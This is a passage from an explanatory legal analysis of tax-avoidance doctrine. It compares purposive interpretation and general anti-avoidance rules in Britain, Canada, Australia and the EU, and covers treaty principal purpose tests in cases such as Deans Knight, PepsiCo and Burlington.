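The exemption covered shares subject to any "contract, agreement, arrangement or condition which makes provision" of the required kind. Both banks' conditions fit those words literally, and the Court of Appeal applied the literal reading. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lord Reed looked at why Parliament had created the exemption. Shares that an employee may forfeit are hard to value when the employee receives them, so Parliament postponed the tax until the restriction ended. A second exemption, intended for companies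 with a wide or employee-controlled shareholding, then removed the postponed tax, and the banks had designed their companies to qualify for it. Reed held that "provision" meant provision with a business or commercial purpose. The banks' conditions had no such purpose, so the shares were not restricted securities.

The tax authority also wanted to treat the bonuses as cash, but the court refused because the employees had received real shares whose value depended on investments. Some employees who kept theirs until 2006 redeemed them for more than £1,500 each. The court taxed the shares at their value when the employees received them. It took the condition into account in that valuation, though not in deciding whether the exemption applied, because the two rules had different purposes.

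The statutory wording explains much of the contrast. The provisions Mayes relied on set out a calculation, and every figure he put into it was correct. The banks had to show that their shares belonged to a category, and Reed could define that category by the problem the rules were meant to solve. But few advisers could have been confident of this distinction in 2004. The share rules were also long and detailed, Reed called the banks' arguments "forceful", and two appeal courts had accepted that the conditions made the shares restricted securities.

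Berry's case shows how fine the distinction can be. His statute also defined a loss by subtraction, as the amount by which the price paid exceeded the price received. The Upper Tribunal still held that it meant a real loss, because Parliament had used ordinary commercial words instead of "algebra". In *Timothy Watts v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2022), the First-tier Tribunal considered another gilt scheme from 2003–04 and, 18 years later, allowed the taxpayer part of the loss he had claimed.

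### Empty buildings and empty companies

The UK Supreme Court restated the approach in *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021). The dispute concerned business rates, a local tax on commercial property. The owner of an empty building must pay the tax, and the statute defines the owner as "the person entitled to possession". Property companies leased their empty buildings to shell companies, which then went into liquidation or were dissolved. The landlords argued that they were no longer entitled to possession and so owed nothing. The councils' claims were test cases for 55 others, some worth millions of pounds.

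The court ruled unanimously for the councils, which at that stage had to show only that they had reasonable grounds for their claims. Parliament taxes empty buildings partly to encourage owners to bring them back into use. A shell company with no business and no assets cannot do that, whatever the terms of its lease. The court therefore read "entitled to possession" as requiring a real and practical ability to use the building or let someone else use it, which the landlords had never given up.

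One lease to one empty company was enough, so the judges did not need a self-cancelling series of steps. Nor did they need to declare the leases shams or ignore the shell companies' separate existence. In March 2023, in *Fanning v HMRC*, the Court of Appeal drew on the UK Supreme Court's reasoning and stressed the importance of identifying a provision's purpose.

*Hurstwood* makes it harder for planners to rely on terms with a settled legal meaning. "Loss" and "gain" are words that businesspeople use, so it was natural to read them commercially in *Ramsay*. Entitlement to possession, the term in *Hurstwood*, is a property law concept, and under that law the shell companies held it.

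## General anti-avoidance rules in Canada, Australia, Britain and the European Union

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statutory provision that cancels the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if the taxpayer met every specific rule. Under the Ramsay approach, a British judge reads a provision for its purpose and has to allow the benefit if the taxpayer still qualifies, but a GAAR lets the judge refuse it if the arrangement is abusive.

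Taxpayers sometimes win on a purposive reading, as David Mayes did with his insurance policies. Solicitors Journal's *Elborne v HMRC* describes a more recent case in which the Court of Appeal held that a 2003 scheme for avoiding inheritance tax had worked. HMRC, the British tax authority, relied on the Ramsay approach, but the judges found its argument too general and not tied to the wording of the statute. They noted that the scheme predated Britain's GAAR.

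A legislature can close each gap with a specific rule, but usually does so after planners have used it, and they can work around the new rule too. Canada enacted its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 1988, four years after its Supreme Court held in *Stubart* that a transaction could be effective for tax without a business purpose.

### Canada: the reason behind a provision

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) reduced the Canadian rule to three questions:

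1. Did a transaction or series of transactions produce a tax benefit?
2. Was it an avoidance transaction, meaning one not arranged primarily for genuine non-tax purposes?
3. Was the avoidance abusive, because the benefit would not fit the object, spirit or purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

The taxpayer has to disprove that there was a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction, while the government has to prove abuse. If it is unclear whether there was abuse, the taxpayer wins.

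Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, had large leasing income and wanted deductions to set against it. On December 17, 1996, it bought trailers from Transamerica Leasing for $120 million, their market value, using about $100 million borrowed from a bank. It leased the trailers to another company, which leased them back to Transamerica. Transamerica paid its rent in advance, and the intermediate company deposited an amount equal to the bank loan to cover its own rent. A bond secured the payment Canada Trustco could expect at the end of the lease. Canada Trustco ran little financial risk, and for 1997 it claimed $31,196,700 in depreciation on the trailers.

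The government argued that Parliament meant this deduction for owners who bear a real economic cost. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. The depreciation rules depended on "cost", which meant the amount paid for the asset, and Parliament had said so expressly where it wanted financial risk to matter. The House of Lords had reasoned similarly about the Irish pipeline a year earlier. The Canadian court added that the lack of a non-tax purpose could not by itself establish abuse.

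The Supreme Court of Canada decided a companion case about a partnership, *Mathew v. Canada*, on the same day. It applied the same three questions and denied the deductions. TaxPage (2026), a Canadian law firm's site, describes the transaction in *Mathew* as a trade in tax losses and concludes from the two cases that the outcome depends on the facts.

#### Copthorne and the later step

*Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Canada* (2011) concerned how loosely the steps in a series can be connected. A company's paid-up capital is roughly what shareholders have invested in its shares, and the company can return that amount to them without paying a dividend. Copthorne, a Li family company, owned a subsidiary whose shares were almost worthless but had paid-up capital of about $67.4 million, according to a judgment on the Tax Court of Canada's website.

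The family wanted to merge the two companies. When a parent merges with its own subsidiary, the subsidiary's paid-up capital disappears, because money that shareholders put into the parent, and that the parent then put into the subsidiary, would otherwise count twice. In 1993 Copthorne therefore sold the subsidiary to its own foreign parent. The two companies now had the same parent, so merging them preserved the capital. In 1995 the merged company bought back shares from its foreign owner and treated the payment as a return of capital. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bad News for Aggressive Taxpayers* reports that the government wanted to treat $58 million of it as a dividend.

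The 1993 sale saved no tax until the buy-back, so the government had to show that both belonged to the same series. The International Association of Tax Judges' *Copthorne Holdings Ltd v Canada 2011 SCC 63* explains that a series at common law consists of steps whose final result is settled in advance. A Canadian statute adds related transactions completed "in contemplation of" the series, a phrase the court read as "in relation to" or "because of" the series. Osler's *Supreme Court applies GAAR in Copthorne* notes that the connection need not be strong, but a mere possibility is not enough.

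The court also applied this test backwards in time, so a later transaction can join a series if the parties carry it out because of that series, even if they had not planned it earlier. According to Mondaq's *Crown wins GAAR case in the Supreme Court of Canada*, Copthorne argued that a proposed change to the rules on foreign investment income had prompted the buy-back and broken its connection to the series. The argument failed because the preserved capital was useful only if the company eventually paid it out. Delays and intervening events can still be relevant, according to Mondaq's *Copthorne Holdings*.

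The Canadian rule is far wider than the one in *Craven v White*, where the owners won because no sale was certain when they moved their shares. In Canada a planner gains little by adding uncertainty to a plan. But if a company uses any tax advantage left over from an earlier deal, the government can argue that it did so "because of" that deal. Ordinary companies are protected because the government must still prove abuse. In *Copthorne* it proved abuse because preserving the capital defeated the reason for cancelling it in a merger.

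#### Deans Knight and the search for a rationale

Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company in British Columbia, was short of cash. MLT Aikins' *Recent SCC decision shows a willingness by the court to interpret GAAR* puts the company's unused losses and other deductions at $90 million. A Canadian company can normally set old losses against later profits, but once someone acquires control of the company, section 111(5) of the tax act forbids setting those losses against the profits of a different business. Courts had long held that control meant a majority of the votes.

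Matco, a financing firm, paid Forbes for a debenture convertible into most of the company's equity but only 35% of its votes. Forbes moved its old business to a new company. The remaining shell, renamed Deans Knight, raised $100 million from the public, invested it in corporate debt, and used the old losses to shelter the income. No single investor acquired a majority of the votes before the public offering or through it.

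In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company by seven votes to one. Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman’s GAAR crackdown on offensive corporate loss* reports that the company lost the use of nearly $65 million in losses and other tax credits. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) said it had already deposited about $21.6 million for the tax.

Justice Rowe distinguished the voting test from Parliament's reason for adopting it. According to EY's summary of the ruling, Parliament wanted to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company to use its losses against income from another business. Matco's contract restricted what Forbes could do while Matco looked for a new business to put into the shell, so Matco had much of the power that a majority of votes would have given it. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the GAAR will probably apply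 when a taxpayer achieves a result "functionally equivalent" to the one a provision is meant to prevent.

Justice Côté dissented because she thought Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control and the majority had replaced it with a vague one. An adviser who looked up the meaning of "control" in 2008 would have found a settled answer. But every GAAR case involves a taxpayer who satisfied the text, so the rule would be useless if settled wording were a complete defence. Côté's objection is stronger if clarity was part of the provision's purpose. Justice Rowe's answer to that depends on how confidently a court can separate the provision's aim from the means Parliament chose to achieve it. Parliament later added a specific rule, section 256.1, against this kind of planning.

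#### The 2024 amendments

Parliament strengthened the GAAR through Bill C-59, for transactions on or after January 1, 2024. A transaction is now an avoidance transaction if obtaining the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. Previously, a taxpayer could avoid the rule by showing that the primary purpose was something other than tax, even if tax was an important secondary purpose.

Under a new clause in Canada's rule, a significant lack of economic substance is "an important consideration that tends to indicate" abuse. A transaction may lack substance if the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss hardly change, perhaps because money moves in a circle, if the expected tax benefit is larger than the expected non-tax return, or if tax was almost the entire purpose. The clause resembles the American economic substance doctrine, but a Canadian judge must still consider why the provision the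 taxpayer relied on exists, whereas an American court denies the benefit once a relevant transaction fails either of the doctrine's requirements.

Canada Trustco's trailer deal would probably appear to lack economic substance under this clause, given the prepaid rent and the matching deposit. The company could still argue, as it did in 2005, that Parliament based depreciation on cost and not on risk, but the clause makes that defence harder.

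Before Bill C-59, as TaxPage notes, a successful GAAR assessment only denied the tax benefit. For transactions since June 20, 2024, when the bill became law, the taxpayer also faces a penalty of 25% of that benefit. In the 100-unit example, where the new company saves the owner 28, the penalty would be 7. A taxpayer avoids the penalty by disclosing the transaction, or by showing that it was nearly identical to one that a court or published official guidance had accepted. The government also gets three more years to reassess a transaction that nobody disclosed.

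### Australia: compared with what?

Under Part IVA of Australia's 1936 income tax act, the Commissioner of Taxation may cancel a tax benefit if a reasonable person would conclude that someone took part in a scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining it. There is no separate test of abuse. A scheme can be almost any agreement, plan or course of conduct. The High Court, the country's highest court, described a dominant purpose in *Spotless* (1996) as the "ruling, prevailing, or most influential purpose". Judges infer that purpose from eight listed matters, such as the scheme's timing, its form and substance, and how the parties' finances changed. The taxpayer's private motives are not decisive.

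The Commissioner must also compare the scheme with a counterfactual, meaning what the taxpayer would have done, or could reasonably have done, without it. In the 100-unit example, the owner pays 12 in tax under the scheme. If the alternative is a direct dividend taxed at 40, the benefit is 28. If the owner would otherwise have left the asset in the old company and paid nothing, the scheme produced no benefit.

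Taxpayers used to win by arguing that the ordinary transaction would have cost so much tax that they would never have made it. In 2013 the Australian Parliament told courts to ignore the tax cost when judging whether an alternative is reasonable, and to consider what the scheme achieved apart from tax. If the taxpayer obtained an asset through the scheme, a reasonable alternative must also provide that asset.

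#### PepsiCo and the price of concentrate

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) depended on such a comparison. PepsiCo and its affiliate Stokely-Van Camp, both American companies, let Schweppes Australia bottle and sell drinks such as Pepsi and Gatorade. Schweppes could use the brands and bought the drink concentrate, but the agreements did not provide for a royalty. Schweppes paid another PepsiCo subsidiary, incorporated in Australia, and nothing to the two American companies, according to TPcases' *Australia vs PepsiCo Inc.*

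The Commissioner thought that part of the price was really a royalty for the brands, on which the American companies owed withholding tax for the years ending in June 2018 and 2019. If that argument failed, he relied on the diverted profits tax. This tax on large multinationals belongs to Part IVA and uses the same comparison, but it only requires that obtaining the tax benefit be "a principal purpose" of the scheme, which is easier to prove than a dominant purpose.

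Suppose Schweppes paid 100 for concentrate. If the companies would otherwise have agreed on 90 for concentrate and 10 for the brands, the arrangement avoided 0.5 in tax, because the 10 would have been subject to a 5% withholding tax. If they would still have agreed on 100 for concentrate alone, the arrangement avoided no tax, and their purpose no longer matters.

Justice Moshinsky ruled for the Commissioner at trial. Allens' *High Court clarifies tax treatment of IP embedded royalties in PepsiCo case* (2025) reports that on appeal, Justices Perram and Jackman found no reasonable alternative in which Schweppes paid a royalty, but Justice Colvin disagreed. All three accepted that if there had been a tax benefit, the American companies would have had a principal purpose of obtaining it.

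The High Court dismissed the Commissioner's appeals on August 13, 2025. All seven judges agreed that no withholding tax was due, because nobody had paid the money to the two American companies. On the diverted profits tax they split four to three. Gilbert + Tobin's *High Court delivers sweet victory to brand owners in PepsiCo royalty fight* names Justices Gordon, Edelman, Steward and Gleeson as the majority. They held that Schweppes had paid only for concentrate and that PepsiCo, as EY's *PepsiCo win* puts it, "did not obtain a tax benefit in connection with a scheme". Schweppes was an independent company that had negotiated the price commercially. The Commissioner's alternative kept the same total price but described part of it as a royalty, which the majority did not think reflected the real bargain.

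Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones thought the payments were partly for the brands and would have applied the diverted profits tax. Across the three courts, six judges rejected that tax and five would have imposed it. The disagreement is understandable, because Schweppes plainly valued the brands and would probably not have bought the concentrate without them. But the Commissioner needed a different deal that the companies might reasonably have made, and describing the existing deal in a new way was weak evidence that there was one.

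Mallesons' *PepsiCo prevails in High Court but how long will refreshment last* predicts that the decision will also serve as a precedent for Australia's general rule. The decision helps most when independent parties have bargained over the terms. In the 100-unit example, the owner controls both companies, so there is no such bargain and a judge would have to imagine one.

### Britain: could anyone reasonably defend it?

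In 2010 the British government asked the barrister Graham Aaronson to study whether the country needed a general anti-avoidance rule. His group recommended a narrow rule against abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2020). Britain calls its rule a general anti-abuse rule to reflect that aim. It applies to arrangements made since July 17, 2013.

The British rule covers arrangements if one of their main purposes was a tax advantage, which is a low threshold. Most of the protection for taxpayers comes from the definition of abuse. Under what lawyers call the double reasonableness test, HMRC must show that entering into the arrangements or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC loses if informed people could reasonably regard the plan as reasonable, even if the judge does not. The judge considers whether the results fit the principles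 behind the legislation, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the planner meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules.

HMRC normally has to consult an advisory panel before it uses the GAAR. HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel, which currently has six members, according to the GAAR Advisory Panel's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Three members consider each case, usually within 60 days of receiving the material, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. HMRC can go ahead against the panel's advice. A tribunal must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it.

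#### The panel's opinions

Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways to pay employees or directors. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) describes an opinion from that year about a Mr A, who owed £460,000 to a company of which he was the only director and shareholder. The parties routed £500,000 through offshore trusts to cancel his debt without the tax that a dividend or an unpaid loan would have attracted, which the panel found unreasonable.

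Up to April 2019 the panel had sided with HMRC in every case. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* describes the first exception, which also involved a shareholder's debt. A company had lent money to M, its majority shareholder and director, and would have owed tax if M did not repay. A subsidiary then lent M the money to do so. The panel accepted that these were tax arrangements but considered them a reasonable course of action. Unlike Mr A, M still owed the money, though to a different company, and this may partly explain the result.

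The most recent opinion, dated July 29, went against another arrangement for disguising pay (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026). A January 30 opinion from the panel dealt with a less familiar subject, gifts of company shares to an employee trust to reduce inheritance tax.

Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that a panel of tax professionals would tolerate more avoidance than the public does. The panel's many opinions in HMRC's favour are only weak evidence against that prediction, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has mostly chosen easy ones. Tax Adviser complains that the cases are so repetitive that advisers have little guidance on anything but employment schemes.

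#### Two directors and some gold

*Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), decided by the First-tier Tribunal, was the first tribunal case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion. The company promised to pay £300,000 into a trust for employees within ten years. It then bought £300,000 of gold for its two directors, who immediately sold it and used the proceeds to pay the company's bill from the gold dealer. The company therefore owed them £300,000, which they later drew in cash. In return for the gold, the directors took over the company's promise to pay the trust, and they expected that money to come back to them as well.

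The panel called the steps abnormal and contrived. It thought the most likely commercial equivalent was for the company to fund the trust and the trust to lend the money to the directors, which would have been taxable. It used this counterfactual to work out the tax.

The First-tier Tribunal found that the directors had received £300,000 as a reward for their work, so the money was taxable as ordinary earnings. Because the case did not depend on the GAAR, the tribunal did not rule on it. In August 2024 the Upper Tribunal found no arguable grounds for an appeal, according to Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024). No British court or tribunal appears to have decided a case on the GAAR itself yet.

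One reason is that HMRC argues the ordinary law first, and purposive interpretation already defeats many contrived schemes. Another is that a taxpayer who fights a GAAR case and loses can face a penalty of 60% of the counteracted tax, introduced in September 2016. The penalty would be 16.8 on the owner's saving of 28. Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* calls the reluctance to appeal "hardly a surprise".

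### The European Union: arrangements that are not genuine

Article 6 of the EU's 2016 anti-avoidance directive required member states to apply a common minimum rule to corporate tax from 2019. A country must ignore an arrangement, or a series of arrangements, if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage, the advantage defeats the object or purpose of the applicable tax law, and the arrangement is not genuine.

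An arrangement is non-genuine "to the extent that" the parties did not put it in place "for valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". That wording lets a tax authority ignore one artificial part and keep the rest. If a company sets up a real factory abroad and adds an empty holding company above it, the authority can disregard the holding company and still recognise the factory. It then calculates the tax under national law.

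A commercial reason has to reflect economic reality, but a lack of substance is not enough for the rule to apply. In *Nordcurrent* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered an almost identical rule about dividends paid to parent companies. It held that the fact that a subsidiary is non-genuine does not by itself prove that its parent obtained an advantage contrary to the purpose of the dividend exemption. It also held that if the parent had originally set up the subsidiary for commercial reasons, the authority could not look only at the subsidiary's condition when it paid the dividends.

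The directive does not assign the burden of proof. In earlier cases on similar rules, the Court of Justice refused to let tax authorities presume abuse just because a company is of a certain general type. The authorities need at least some evidence before they can ask the taxpayer for a justification.

### How the four designs compare

| | Canada | Australia | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
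| **Series or scheme** | Steps settled in advance, plus related ones taken because of them | Almost any plan or course of conduct | Any arrangement or series, enforceable or not | An arrangement or series, with one or more steps |
| **Tax purpose** | One of the main purposes since 2024 | Dominant purpose. A principal purpose for the diverted profits tax | One of the main purposes | One of the main purposes |
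| **Evidence of abuse** | The benefit defeats the provision's rationale. Lack of economic substance points towards abuse | No separate test. Courts rely on purpose and a reasonable counterfactual | Nobody could reasonably regard the steps as reasonable | The benefit defeats the law's purpose, and the arrangement is not genuine |
| **Burden of proof** | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | Taxpayer | HMRC, on abuse and on the adjustment | Mostly national law, but the authority needs initial evidence |
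| **Powers** | Deny the benefit and add a 25% penalty, with exceptions | Cancel the benefit and usually add a penalty | Make "just and reasonable" adjustments after consulting the panel, with a possible 60% penalty | Ignore the arrangement and apply national tax law |

Canada, Britain and the European Union set a weak purpose requirement that most deliberate tax planning would meet, so their rules depend mainly on how they define abuse. Australia's general rule requires a stronger purpose but has no separate test of abuse, which is one reason the counterfactual matters so much there.

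The main objection to all of these rules is that people should be able to work out their tax before they act, which is also Polito's objection to Hand's ruling in *Gregory*. In Britain, HMRC even expects taxpayers to apply the GAAR to their own returns, according to its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2021). Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) took the first version of that guidance to mean that taxpayers may no longer use their ingenuity to cut their tax "by any lawful means".

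The British design answers this objection best in theory. HMRC has to prove that no reasonable view supports the plan, an outside panel gives its opinion first, and the guidance contains many examples of acceptable choices. But taxpayers cannot refer a plan to the panel themselves, and the lack of court rulings leaves advisers to guess where reasonable disagreement ends. A heavy penalty for losing makes taxpayers less likely to test that limit in court.

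Canadian taxpayers have more case law to consult, and they still get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a transaction is abusive. *Deans Knight* weakened that protection, because a court that states a provision's aim broadly will find fewer cases unclear. The exceptions to the new penalty restore some protection for people who disclose a plan or copy one that a court has accepted.

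In Australia, a company is protected under *PepsiCo* if it can show that it had no realistic alternative under which it would have paid more tax. The company has to prove this, and after three rounds of litigation the judges were still almost evenly divided on whether PepsiCo had done so. The EU directive applies only to non-genuine arrangements, which gives European companies with real staff and business a fairly dependable defence, although 27 countries apply the directive through their own courts.

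The uncertainty also affects some taxpayers more than others. Vern Krishna's *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* stresses that Canadian courts still weigh the rule against a taxpayer's right to arrange their affairs to pay less tax. A family choosing between a salary and a dividend faces little risk from any of these rules. Matco kept its votes at 35% because it knew exactly where the limit was, and a planner with that knowledge can reasonably bear more of the risk than someone who never looked for the limit.

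## The principal purpose test in tax treaties

A general anti-avoidance rule mainly protects one country's own tax statutes. When money crosses a border, a planner may also rely on a tax treaty, in which two countries agree which of them may tax each kind of income. Since 2017, many treaties have included a principal purpose test (PPT). It denies a treaty benefit if obtaining that benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it fits the treaty's aims.

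### Treaty shopping

Suppose a British company owes 100 in interest to a lender in the Cayman Islands. Britain imposes a 20% withholding tax, which the borrower deducts before paying, so the lender receives 80. But under Britain's treaty with Ireland, only Ireland may tax interest that an Irish resident earns in Britain. So the lender forms an Irish company and transfers the loan to it. The borrower then withholds nothing, and the Irish company receives the full 100.

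The company still has to pass the money back without owing much Irish tax. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales, in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), describes two ways. The lender can transfer the claim for almost nothing, so the interest becomes a profit the company can distribute. Or the company can agree to buy the claim for its full value, owe the lender the price, and pay that debt with the interest. If running the company costs 2, the lender ends up with 98 instead of 80.

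Lawyers call this treaty shopping. A person who cannot claim a treaty's benefits obtains them through a company that can. The treaty's ordinary conditions may not prevent it. The Irish company really is resident in Ireland, and if the lender transfers the claim outright, the company may also be the claim's "beneficial owner", as the treaty requires.

Where no PPT applied, tax authorities had to rely on domestic rules, and the highest courts of Canada and India reached opposite results. *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021) concerned a company with oil and gas rights in Alberta. In 2012 its American owners moved its shares to a new company in Luxembourg, which sold them the next year at a gain of more than C$380 million. Canada's treaty with Luxembourg exempted the gain, so the government invoked the Canadian GAAR.

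The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the company by six votes to three. Justice Côté, who later dissented in *Deans Knight*, reasoned that Canada had known how lightly Luxembourg taxed such companies. She said Canada could have limited the exemption to companies with real economic ties to Luxembourg, but had chosen to attract foreign investment instead. In dissent, Justices Rowe and Martin, joined by the Chief Justice, thought that the treaty gave taxing rights to the country with the closest economic connection to the gain, and that this company had no genuine connection with Luxembourg.

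The American investment firm Tiger Global held its stake in Flipkart, an online retailer, through companies in Mauritius. In 2018, these companies sold the stake and claimed an exemption under India's tax treaty with Mauritius. The Supreme Court of India ruled against them on January 15, 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *What did the Supreme Court hold on Tiger Global* gives two main grounds. The exemption covered only direct sales of Indian shares, but Flipkart was a Singapore company whose value came largely from India. The court also upheld the tax authority's preliminary finding that the Mauritius companies were conduits designed to avoid tax. The companies held Mauritian tax residency certificates, but the court ruled that these did not prevent it from examining the arrangement.

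DLA Piper (2026) reads the ruling as a stricter use of India's GAAR that unsettles earlier Supreme Court precedents. The Indian government has since amended the GAAR to protect investments made before April 2017, although Vasudevan, Vasudevan and Hotwani (2026), in *India's GAAR grandfathering of legacy investments*, still see open questions about how the court's reasoning applies. A further change in early December let eligible investors claim treaty benefits with a residency certificate and some extra disclosures, according to Business Today's *Tiger Global tax case* (2026).

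Côté relied on the treaty Canada and Luxembourg had negotiated and found that it did not require substance. EY (2026) advises its clients that, after Tiger Global, investors in India must show that their companies have commercial substance and make their own decisions. An investor reading either treaty would have had trouble predicting which approach a court would take, whereas a treaty with a PPT at least states the standard.

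### The wording, part by part

The principal purpose test (PPT) comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes a model tax treaty and a commentary on it. The OECD (2017) put the test in Article 29(9) of its model, and a United Nations paper (2017) proposed the same text for the UN's model. The test also appears in Article 7(1) of a multilateral convention that dozens of countries signed in June 2017. The convention modifies an existing treaty if both parties list it, so countries do not have to renegotiate their treaties one by one.

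The test applies if it is "reasonable to conclude" from all the relevant facts that someone wanted the benefit. A tax authority does not need conclusive proof of intent, but it cannot infer a purpose just because a benefit resulted, and the OECD commentary warns against assuming one lightly. If the treaty benefit is the only reasonable explanation for an arrangement, the authority may conclude that the benefit was a principal purpose. In the example, the Irish company only collects and forwards interest, and the lender has no evident reason to form it other than the treaty benefit.

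Obtaining the benefit need only be "one of the principal purposes", not the main one. The threshold is about as low as the British GAAR's. The commentary describes someone who moves to a treaty country before selling property, partly to obtain tax relief and partly to make the sale easier. The relief can still be a principal purpose. Relief is unlikely to be a principal purpose if the arrangement is inseparable from a core commercial activity and the wish for relief did not shape its form.

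The arrangement must have resulted "directly or indirectly" in the benefit. In another of the commentary's examples, a company acquires, for ordinary commercial reasons, a loan that pays 4% interest. It then transfers the loan to a subsidiary in a treaty country in return for notes that pay 3.9%. On a loan of 1,000, the subsidiary receives 40 a year free of withholding tax, passes on 39 and keeps 1. The loan is genuine, but the subsidiary's tax relief results indirectly from the transfer, so a court has to consider the transfer's purpose as well.

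Even when all these conditions are met, the taxpayer keeps the benefit if it is established that granting it would fit "the object and purpose of the relevant provisions". The rule has no wording on who must establish this, but in practice the taxpayer has to. Older OECD guidance, which the Court of Appeal quotes in *Burlington*, was better for taxpayers. Under that guidance, a benefit was withheld only if there was a main tax purpose and the benefit would also defeat the treaty's aims. The PPT drops the second condition and instead makes an exception for benefits that fit those aims.

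Two examples from the commentary show how much depends on the exception. In one, a company owns shares in a foreign company whose dividends bear a 25% withholding tax. It keeps the shares but assigns its right to declared but unpaid dividends to an independent financial institution in a country whose treaty reduces the tax to zero. On dividends of 100, this saves 25 in tax, which the two can share. The OECD considers obtaining treaty relief a principal purpose of the assignment, and granting it contrary to the treaty's aims.

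In the other example, a company has owned 24% of a foreign company for five years. A new treaty sets a lower tax on dividends for shareholders with at least 25%, so the company buys another 1%, mainly to qualify. Under the model treaty's rates, the tax on dividends of 100 falls from 15 to 5. Getting the lower rate is plainly a principal purpose here too, but the company keeps it, because the 25% line is arbitrary and an investor who genuinely buys enough shares to cross it has done what the treaty requires.

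### Burlington and the price of a tax exemption

*Burlington* tested the difference between use and abuse in a sale where both sides knew that the buyer's tax position affected the price. Lehman Brothers' European company in London collapsed in September 2008. It turned out to have enough money to pay its creditors in full, so they could also claim interest for the years they had waited. One creditor, SAAD Investments, was a Cayman Islands company in liquidation. By 2016 it had recovered its principal of about £142 million but was still waiting for about £90 million in interest. Britain would probably tax that interest at 20%, and SAAD had no way to recover the tax.

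In February 2018 the liquidators asked a broker to sell the right to the interest. The buyer was Burlington Loan Management, an Irish investment company with stakes in more than 400 claims against Lehman. It expected to reclaim the British tax under the treaty with Ireland, so the interest was worth more to Burlington than to SAAD.

| £ million | If SAAD had kept the claim | After the sale, with the tax reclaimed |
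|---|---|---|
| **SAAD** | 72.6 | 82.4 |
| **Broker** | 0 | 1.15 |
| **Burlington** | 0 | 7.15 |
| **British tax** | 18.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 90.7 | 90.7 |

Measured this way, the whole gain came from the tax relief. If Burlington could not have reclaimed the tax, it would have paid £83.55 million and received £72.6 million.

When the sale took place, the treaty did not yet contain the PPT, but it had a similarly worded clause from 1998. That clause withdrew the exemption if one of the main purposes of anyone involved in assigning a debt claim was "to take advantage of" the exemption. HMRC argued that taking advantage of the exemption meant only obtaining its benefit. HMRC lost in the First-tier Tribunal, the Upper Tribunal and, on April 20, 2026, the Court of Appeal, where the three judges were unanimous. By early December there was no public sign of a further appeal.

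The lower tribunals had held that Burlington's only purpose was profit, and that it had merely taken the exemption into account when setting its price. HMRC reasonably replied that nearly everyone who avoids tax does so to make or keep money. In an earlier case, a family had moved a betting business to Gibraltar to escape British betting duty, and the Court of Appeal held that wanting to save the business was no defence. Lord Justice Snowden found the precedents hard to reconcile. He left the question open and assumed, in HMRC's favour, that obtaining the exemption was among Burlington's main purposes.

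HMRC still lost because Snowden read "take advantage of" as obtaining a benefit in a way that defeats the treaty's object and purpose. The same court had read a similar clause that way in 2025, in a dispute over aircraft loans to the airline Vietjet. He reasoned that if the words covered any deliberate use of the exemption, the treaty would defeat its own purpose by denying relief to any Irish resident who had counted on receiving it.

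Snowden also rejected HMRC's counterfactual, in which SAAD kept the claim and paid the tax. That comparison may suit a transfer between connected companies, but Burlington was independent and had bargained at arm's length. The treaty entitled it, as an Irish resident, to bid on the basis that only Ireland would tax the interest. Other buyers, such as pension funds exempt from British tax and British companies with losses to use, could have offered a similar price. When SAAD's liquidators agreed the price, they did not know which kind of buyer they had.

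Snowden thought the clause would plainly have applied if SAAD had formed its own Irish subsidiary, transferred the claim to it and taken the money back as a dividend. SAAD would then have received the treaty's benefits through a company it controlled, as the lender in the 100-unit interest example does. Instead, SAAD sold the claim outright and gave up any say over what happened to the interest.

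The court rejected Burlington's argument that the clause covered only artificial arrangements, so a genuine commercial deal can still fall under it. Until 1998 the clause had an exception for assignments made for genuine commercial reasons, but Britain and Ireland removed it. Artificial steps are still useful evidence of abuse.

Lady Justice Falk agreed with Snowden and defended a comparison from a 1968 case. In that case, a bank had bought a company's debt at a price that was profitable only because of the bank's tax treatment, and the judge likened the bank to a trader who buys goods for £20 and sells them for £30. HMRC said the comparison failed because the trader, unlike the bank, would make a profit even without a tax deduction. Falk replied that the judge had made the comparison when tax rates were above 40%. At 40%, a trader who could not deduct the £20 would owe £12 on the sale and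 lose money, yet nobody would say that the trader's purpose was to obtain a deduction.

The ruling is weakest on the treaty's aims. Snowden thought the exemption promoted the movement of capital between Britain and Ireland by encouraging Burlington to bid more. But the sale did not bring new money to a British business. Lehman already owed the interest, and most of Burlington's payment went to a company in the Cayman Islands. The better reason for the result is that Burlington owned the claim, bore its remaining risks and passed nothing back to SAAD after paying for it.

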